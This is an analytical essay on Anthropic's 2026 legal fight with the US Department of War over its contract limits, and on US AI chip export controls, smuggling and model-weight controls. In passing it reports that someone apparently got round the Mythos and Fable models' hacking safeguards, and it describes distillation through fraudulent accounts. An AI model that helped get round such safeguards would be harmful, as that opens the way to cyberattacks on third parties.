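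The courts disagreed on free speech, though they considered the same few weeks of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without the department punishing it. Talks continued even after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January. The department acted only after Amodei refused the contract term. Lin gave more weight to the fact that nobody raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute had reached the press. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown.

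Amodei refused the term and criticised the department in the same public statement, so the order of events doesn't show which one the department was reacting to. The memo is better evidence, and it supports Lin, since a company's press interviews are irrelevant to whether its software will fail. The breadth of the punishment also supports Lin, because Hegseth's post told defence contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with the military. Still, the department might have excluded Claude from its own systems over the contract term alone. Katsas was reviewing only that exclusion, so his conclusion is more plausible than it would be for the whole campaign.

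Government lawyers did not defend the full scope of Hegseth's post. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude in work for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing military software.

The courts also disagreed about how the department handled the decision. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the formal determination until 19 March, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it. Katsas considered any error harmless because Anthropic then had a chance to respond, and Hegseth turned the company down on 3 June. Lin thought the government had shown no urgency that justified acting before the company could respond.

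On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence, but the split vote and Lin's opposite conclusion give the court some reason to rehear the case. The second designation stays in force in the meantime.

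### The companies that replaced Anthropic

Hegseth had told Amodei at their meeting that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and it did find willing ones. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's post. xAI also agreed to supply classified networks, as did Google in April.

| Supplier | Autonomous weapons | Mass domestic surveillance | What the supplier can do about a breach |
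|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the dispute | Banned | Banned | Cannot see or stop it |
| OpenAI | February: may not direct them; July: force requires "appropriate human judgment" | Will not support it | Run its own filters, send cleared staff, end the agreement |
| Google | Not without "appropriate human oversight and control" | Contract has wording against it | No veto; must change safety settings on request |
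| xAI | Any lawful purpose | Any lawful purpose | No special power made public |

OpenAI's limits cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's. Its February limit on weapons was close to Anthropic's ban, but its July principles are looser. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, so OpenAI's agreement presumably contains that term as well as the limits. The published parts of the agreement don't show which wording would prevail if the two conflicted.

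OpenAI's means of enforcement are stronger in theory. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, so they depended on the department's honesty, whereas OpenAI also has its filters. This difference fits poorly with Katsas's reasoning, because if the danger is that a supplier might deny the military some function of its software, OpenAI seems better able to do that than Anthropic was.

It is not clear why the department accepted limits from OpenAI after refusing them from Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and said the administration disliked Anthropic for supporting regulation and for not supporting Trump. He was describing a competitor on the day he lost the work to it, so his account warrants some caution. OpenAI's wording may do little more than restate rules the military already follows, in which case the department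 gave up little or nothing. Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for arguing in public, and both explanations could be true.

### How long Claude stayed in use

Civilian agencies dropped Claude fastest. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. The Department of War gave itself six months, which suggests that Claude was much harder to replace there. During that time, the department required Anthropic to keep supplying a product it had just declared a danger to national security. Anthropic raised this contradiction in court.

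Accounts of what happened next conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. But Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended only one of the two designations, so contractors had reason to be unsure what the law required. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a more powerful model that it first offered for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, soon began deploying it. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together on Mythos.

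It is unclear whether the department met its own 1 September deadline. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the appeals court ruled, lawyers were advising contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products, so some were evidently still using them. The government seems to have removed Claude from much of its ordinary work while still wanting Anthropic's best model for tasks that no other model could do as well. If so, Anthropic's technical lead protected it from complete exclusion but did not restore the two limits.

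### Effects on military practice

There is no sign that the refusal affected whether the military uses AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. It is still unclear whether the department ever planned to use Claude for either purpose. If it did, it could now turn to xAI, whose known terms allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused alone while at least three other suppliers were willing, so its refusal would be expected to have little effect, based on the earlier arithmetic on suppliers.

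Any effect on timing was probably small. OpenAI's agreement came the same day, though signing a contract is much faster than rebuilding software around a different model. Staff who had to replace Claude in mid-2026 presumably lost some time, and perhaps some quality. Johansen and Kruck describe this kind of trade-off, in which a government gives up some competence to gain control. But the delay would have affected permitted work, such as intelligence analysis, more than the two uses Anthropic wanted to prevent.

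The refusal's clearest effect was on who supplied the technology. Anthropic lost most of its military business to its competitors, at least for a time. But the same armed forces kept using AI, so the change mattered more to the companies than to the people the limits were meant to protect.

The refusal's effect on *the terms* depends on the comparison. The limits are looser than they were in January 2026, because two flat bans gave way to vaguer wording at OpenAI and Google and to no known limits at xAI. But Anthropic could not have kept the January terms, since the department had already decided to end them. The realistic alternative was for Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" quietly. OpenAI would then have been under less pressure to announce limits, and the terms might now be looser still. This is a guess, but it is the most plausible way the refusal could have changed military practice.

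### Effects on law, debate and other companies

Anthropic's refusal had a larger effect on the law, where the result so far is mixed for companies that want to set limits. Lin's ruling protects a supplier that criticises the government publicly and prevents officials from using the narrower law against an open disagreement over terms. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the department use the 2018 law to exclude a supplier for enforcing limits that the supplier has stated honestly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that this turns a protection against foreign spies into a way to pressure contractors. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its reading of the ruling is close to Henderson's.

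The punishment also made refusal more expensive for other suppliers. Anthropic told Lin's court that more than a hundred business customers had expressed doubts about working with it, and that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars had already switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A rival laboratory considering similar limits would have noticed these consequences. In the earlier model, this lowers every supplier's probability of refusing, whereas a norm raises it.

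Fifteen outside briefs backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one backed the department. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and the American Civil Liberties Union. In October Leon Panetta, a former Secretary of Defense, was among those who urged the full court to rehear the case. The briefs show that the objection extended beyond one company and one political camp, but they are a poor measure of public opinion, since people who object to a decision have more reason to file a brief.

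Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity, while their employers were taking over the company's work. A norm against these two uses therefore seems to have some support among the people who build the models, but it has not yet led any of their employers to turn the department down.

Other companies changed their published terms after the dispute. OpenAI's July principles and Google's April contract both address the two subjects Anthropic had raised. The timing suggests that the dispute influenced them, because silence on either subject would by then have attracted attention. Neither company adopted a flat ban on autonomous weapons that it could enforce against the department's reading of the law. If the full D.C. Circuit leaves September's ruling in place, a company that insisted on such a ban would risk being excluded from other firms'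 defence contracts as well as losing its own.

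## Export controls: what they delay and for whom

Anthropic tried to limit its own country's armed forces. Governments more often try to limit those of other countries, and export controls are one of their main tools. An export control can affect who gets a technology and when, but it does not restrict the military of the state that imposes it. The US Army can buy as many advanced AI chips as it can pay for, while American law restricts purchases by any buyer in China.

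### How an export control works

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses dual-use exports. An exporter looks up its product on a control list, which lists AI chips as 3A090 and computers containing them as 4A090, and then checks the destination. If the combination requires a licence, BIS and other agencies review the application under a stated policy. A "presumption of denial" means they refuse almost all applications, while "case-by-case review" gives applicants a real chance.

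Some exports need a licence because of the customer or the purpose. End-user rules restrict sales to particular buyers, such as a foreign army or a company on a government blacklist. End-use rules restrict sales for particular purposes, such as designing missiles, if the exporter knows or should know about them. An AI company's usage policy sets similar limits, but breaking export rules can lead to prison.

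American export controls also cover some goods made abroad. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, has them made in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss most of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad is subject to American law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. Washington can therefore forbid a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer, whereas the Song court's trade bans had no force beyond its own border. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added further rules of this kind in December 2024.

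The chip controls cover all of China because an army could easily evade a rule against military buyers alone by getting chips through a civilian company. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a model that plans air strikes. Vaynman and Volpe would call such a technology widespread and its military uses hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Export controls can still work because, unlike a treaty, they don't require the rival's consent or an inspection of its bases.

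### CoCom and the Soviet lag in computing

Western governments kept similar controls for much longer during the Cold War. From 1950 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, listed goods that its members would not freely sell to the Soviet bloc. By the end it had 17 members, most of them in NATO, along with Japan and Australia. No treaty bound them, but exceptions required unanimity, so the United States could block a French or Japanese sale.

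Limits on computer exports were constantly disputed because a limit that stopped supercomputers would stop office machines a decade later. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let Control Data sell the Soviet Union a Cyber 76, a powerful computer supposedly meant for weather forecasting, because it could also have served military research. In 1989 the United States stopped restricting exports of ordinary personal computers because the Soviet bloc could get similar ones from Taiwan and other places outside CoCom.

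Soviet copies of Western machines give a rough measure of the lag. IBM began delivering its System/360 computers in 1965, and Soviet-bloc factories began producing copies seven years later. In a 1985 report, American intelligence agencies put the lag in microelectronics at four to six years, down from 10 to 12 in the mid-1970s. They attributed much of this narrowing to Western equipment that the Soviet Union had bought illegally or stolen, though they wanted stricter enforcement and so had a reason to stress theft.

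How much of the lag CoCom caused is disputed. The Soviet economy would have fallen behind to some extent without it. Factory managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and introducing a new model interrupted production. Laboratories could often make a few good devices that factories then couldn't make reliably in bulk. The decision to copy IBM also kept the industry behind, because engineers can copy only a machine that already exists. But Soviet intelligence ran a large programme to acquire Western designs and equipment, which would have made little sense if the country could have bought them openly or done without them. CoCom probably added some years to a lag that would have existed anyway, but nobody has found a good way to separate the two causes.

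The best-known breach of the controls took place in the early 1980s, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold a Leningrad shipyard large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The export papers described a simpler machine. An employee of a trading firm involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. After the story became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol.

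American officials blamed Toshiba's sale of machine tools to the Soviet Union for quieter Soviet submarines, which are harder to track. But a quieter class had entered service in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. John Walker, a US Navy officer who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s, had also revealed to the Soviet navy how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. Norwegian police later found that several Western European firms had sold the Soviet Union similar tools. The Toshiba sale may have sped up a change that was already under way.

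The controls also cost the countries that imposed them money. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1987 that the controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985.

### What the Wassenaar Arrangement can and cannot do

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and is much weaker. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods and tell one another about some of the sales they approve or refuse. No member can veto another's exports. Changing the lists requires every member's agreement, so since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several members have introduced new controls on their own rather than wait for Russia to agree.

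According to *Double-edged tech*, a Centre for Future Generations policy brief from around 2024, the Wassenaar Arrangement covers some chipmaking equipment but does not explicitly list AI computing power as dual-use. The arrangement also exempts software that is "generally available to the public". It helps keep national control lists similar, so that exporters in one country don't lose sales to those in another, but it couldn't have produced the controls on AI chips. The United States imposed those controls alone in 2022, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, added their own restrictions.

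### Thresholds and redesigned chips

The first AI chip controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that were fast at both computing and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. As *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) recounts, the company responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that complied with the rule. They had slower connections but kept most of the original computing power.

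BIS closed that gap a year later with rules that took effect in November 2023, summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rules also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to stop companies from building a big computer out of many small chips.

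Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below one of the limits, 2,400. It has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power but faster memory, so it runs large models quite well but is poor for training them. In December 2024 BIS added limits on high-bandwidth memory. A threshold on one property of a chip gives designers a reason to improve the others, and regulators have been slow to respond each time.

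BIS also had to deal with chips that Chinese companies designed and had made abroad. In January 2025, after the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was found to have made parts for the Chinese company Huawei through an intermediary, BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise.

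### The diffusion rule and the H200

The Biden administration's last and most ambitious rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), appeared the same month. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes its three tiers. Eighteen close allies would have had easy access to chips, countries under arms embargoes would have had almost no access, and all other countries would have received a limited quantity. The rule also put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control for the first time.

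None of this was put into practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The official texts show that the government only announced the rescission that month and that the regulation formally remained in place until 19 November 2026, although many accounts say the government rescinded it in May 2025.

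Policy on sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. That summer it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by moving the chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

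The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, while its newer B200 exceeds both. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Exports to military end users remain prohibited.

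That last condition may be hard to enforce. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the approved buyers included companies the Pentagon lists as helping the Chinese military. Such a company can use its chips for online shopping and also sell the military a service that runs on them.

China then held up the sales itself. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of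 licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping any (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, AsiaOne, 2026).

Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. At roughly $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, and ServerNews puts total American approvals by May at 272,000. American approvals may have grown since, or the Reuters figure may be too high.

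Nvidia, the originator in this case, wanted to sell its chips throughout. AsiaOne notes that the January relaxation followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. So the company had some influence over its government's policy, but it still couldn't deliver most of its chips to willing customers.

### The rules in force in December 2026

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A laboratory in Beijing could therefore train a model on restricted chips in Malaysia without bringing the chips into China.

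BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The official text works by controlling the chips, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Data centres that already had both the chips and such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future purchases. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

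Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million. The threshold applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, so a Chinese company might stay below it by renting from unconnected sites. Such sites would work well for answering users' questions but poorly for training one large model.

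| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips at or below H200 level, sold to China | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| More powerful chips, sold to China | Presumption of denial |
| Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence required since November 2026, except for American companies that meet reporting rules |
| Large-scale rental to Chinese companies | Licence required for the chips since November 2026 |
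| Foreign chips made with American technology | Still covered worldwide |
| Weights of closed models | Control category removed in November 2026 |

BIS chose the five additional countries because it thought they posed a high risk of passing chips on to China. Morrison Foerster also notes that the rule contains contestable claims about whether some earlier rental arrangements were legal. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

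### Chips and smuggling

Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in known large AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. Its list covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners of restricted chips have good reason to hide them. But the figures are consistent with a more recent estimate, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, that the two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI.

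Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated from partial evidence that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. *5G CATS* (2026) cites a press estimate that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At $35,000 each, that would be about 29,000 chips, or 115,000 a year, which is close to the think tank's median.

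The research firm SemiAnalysis has a much higher figure. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the firm found more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China by late 2026. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so that would be around a million chips. Several years of smuggling could explain part of the difference, and SemiAnalysis may be counting chips that the others left out.

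Court cases show how export-controlled chips reach China. According to *5G CATS*, police arrested the owner of a Californian server company in October 2026 on an indictment alleging that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. In cases like this, investigators worked from shipping and payment records months or years later because the chips do not transmit their location.

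Even if the highest smuggling estimate is correct, there could still be a real shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much a foreign government's policy affected his business.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models took about seven months on average to match each American record on an index combining many benchmarks. By one estimate in reporting on code-breaking research, the gap had fallen to around 90 days by late 2026.

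The gap is wider in tests of a single dangerous skill. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never gained full control of a program in 41 attempts to exploit recent browser flaws, while the best closed models managed it in about 20. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same help from them.

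A shortage of chips ought to produce a lag longer than seven months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures showing that the cost of the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. If computing power grows at a similar rate, a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power would be between 1.3 and 2.3 years behind (log 5 divided by log 3.5 or log 2). Chinese laboratories seem to have made up much of the difference by concentrating chips on a few projects, using them more efficiently, renting computing power abroad and learning from American models. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, wrote their own low-level code to get around the H800's slow connections.

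This looks like adaptation, but the controls may still have worked, since the gap might have been zero without them. A shortage may also limit how many people can use a model more than it limits how good the best model is.

### China's army and its chip industry

Military purchasing records are the most direct evidence, though they cover only what the Chinese army chose to publish. For *Silicon Twist* (2022), researchers at Georgetown University examined 24 contracts that Chinese military units and state arms makers awarded in 2020. They could identify only 97 AI chips, but the buyers depended on American companies, which had designed nearly all of them.

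Chinese institutions kept buying restricted chips after the controls took effect. In January 2024 Reuters found tenders showing that military bodies, universities with defence links and state institutes had obtained restricted Nvidia chips since 2022, mostly a few at a time. In the October 2025 review that found the notices mentioning DeepSeek, Reuters also found continued requests for Nvidia chips. But a researcher who had read several hundred tenders told Reuters that more military contractors were claiming to use only Huawei chips. The contractors may be exaggerating to please Beijing.

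The controls probably do least to hinder small military uses. A server with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, and DeepSeek's R1 model needs about 700, so a planning staff could run a capable model on a single smuggled server. Training a new frontier model or analysing video from thousands of drones at once takes far more hardware, so a shortage could matter more for those uses. No public study has measured how long the controls have delayed any Chinese military capability.

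The evidence of delay is clearest in chipmaking. TSMC began mass production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Huawei first sold a phone with a Chinese-made one in August 2023, about five years later. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas Nvidia sells millions.

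Chinese chipmakers have nevertheless gained a protected market. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. By August 2026, James thought that domestic suppliers had already captured the market and that the H200 had arrived too late. Huawei's customers may be getting worse chips than they would have bought from Nvidia, but their purchases now fund Huawei's next design.

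### Why model weights are harder to control

Chips are physical, few companies can make them, and frontier training requires them in large numbers. A hundred thousand H200s fill 12,500 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, or about 1,600 tonnes. By contrast, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive or takes less than 40 minutes to send over a fast connection.

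Export controls on chips depend on knowing where the chips go after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the rules assume end use can be verified and diversion detected, but provide no means of doing either. One remedy is to make chips confirm their location. According to sources listed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Nvidia has built software for this, and a House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026.

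The United States currently has no general export control on model weights. The diffusion rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the November 2026 rule removed that control. The control never covered open-weight models, and American export law largely exempts published software anyway.

The government briefly controlled access to particular models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Reports suggested that someone had found a way round the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department ended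 the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

The order's legal basis was doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted all foreign nationals. Still, the order took effect the same day, and Anthropic complied. A state can evidently cut off access to a hosted model much faster than it can stop a shipment of chips, if the developer is under its jurisdiction and has not released the weights.

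Copying a model through its answers is harder to stop. Developers can put millions of questions to a strong model and train a cheaper one on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The November rule regulates chips and computing power but not a model's answers, and BIS has historically held that using software on an American server is not an export if the user receives no code. Prevention therefore falls mainly to the companies, which have to spot suspicious accounts among millions of ordinary ones.

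Know-how is the hardest to control, because it moves with people and published papers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017. If that is right, more of the people who could improve Chinese or European models are staying outside American jurisdiction.

### Delay or self-sufficiency

The main objection to the chip controls is that they push China to build an industry it would otherwise have done without. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. If a control leads other countries to build a replacement, the state that imposed it eventually loses sales and, with them, the power to withhold supply.

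Supporters can answer that replacing a technology takes a long time, and that they never expected the controls to last forever. Europe committed to its Galileo navigation satellites in the early 2000s but offered no service until 2016. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. By that standard, delaying Chinese chipmaking by five years is a success even if China then catches up.

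Suppose China would have relied on American chips until 2040 under free trade, but the controls lead it to make equally good chips by 2032. The United States would then have given up eight years of sales and leverage in exchange for a weaker rival before 2032. People who expect the most important military uses of AI to arrive within a few years will think the exchange worthwhile. Those who expect them to develop over decades, as electricity's did, have more reason to worry about the years after 2032.

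It is also unclear how much the controls sped up China's push for self-sufficiency in chips. Its government set up a large fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls began, and in 2026 it restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chip after Washington had allowed them. Beijing would therefore probably have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, and relaxing the controls is unlikely to stop it. But Chinese internet companies preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them, and the controls gave Huawei customers that subsidies alone might not have won.

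The model order of June 2026 is harder to defend as a way to delay adversaries. It cut off users in allied countries for more than two weeks, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that Washington might switch off overnight. Those governments can now download Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot withdraw. A control that drives allies to a rival's technology may reduce the originating state's influence over who uses AI without stopping any adversary's army from getting it.
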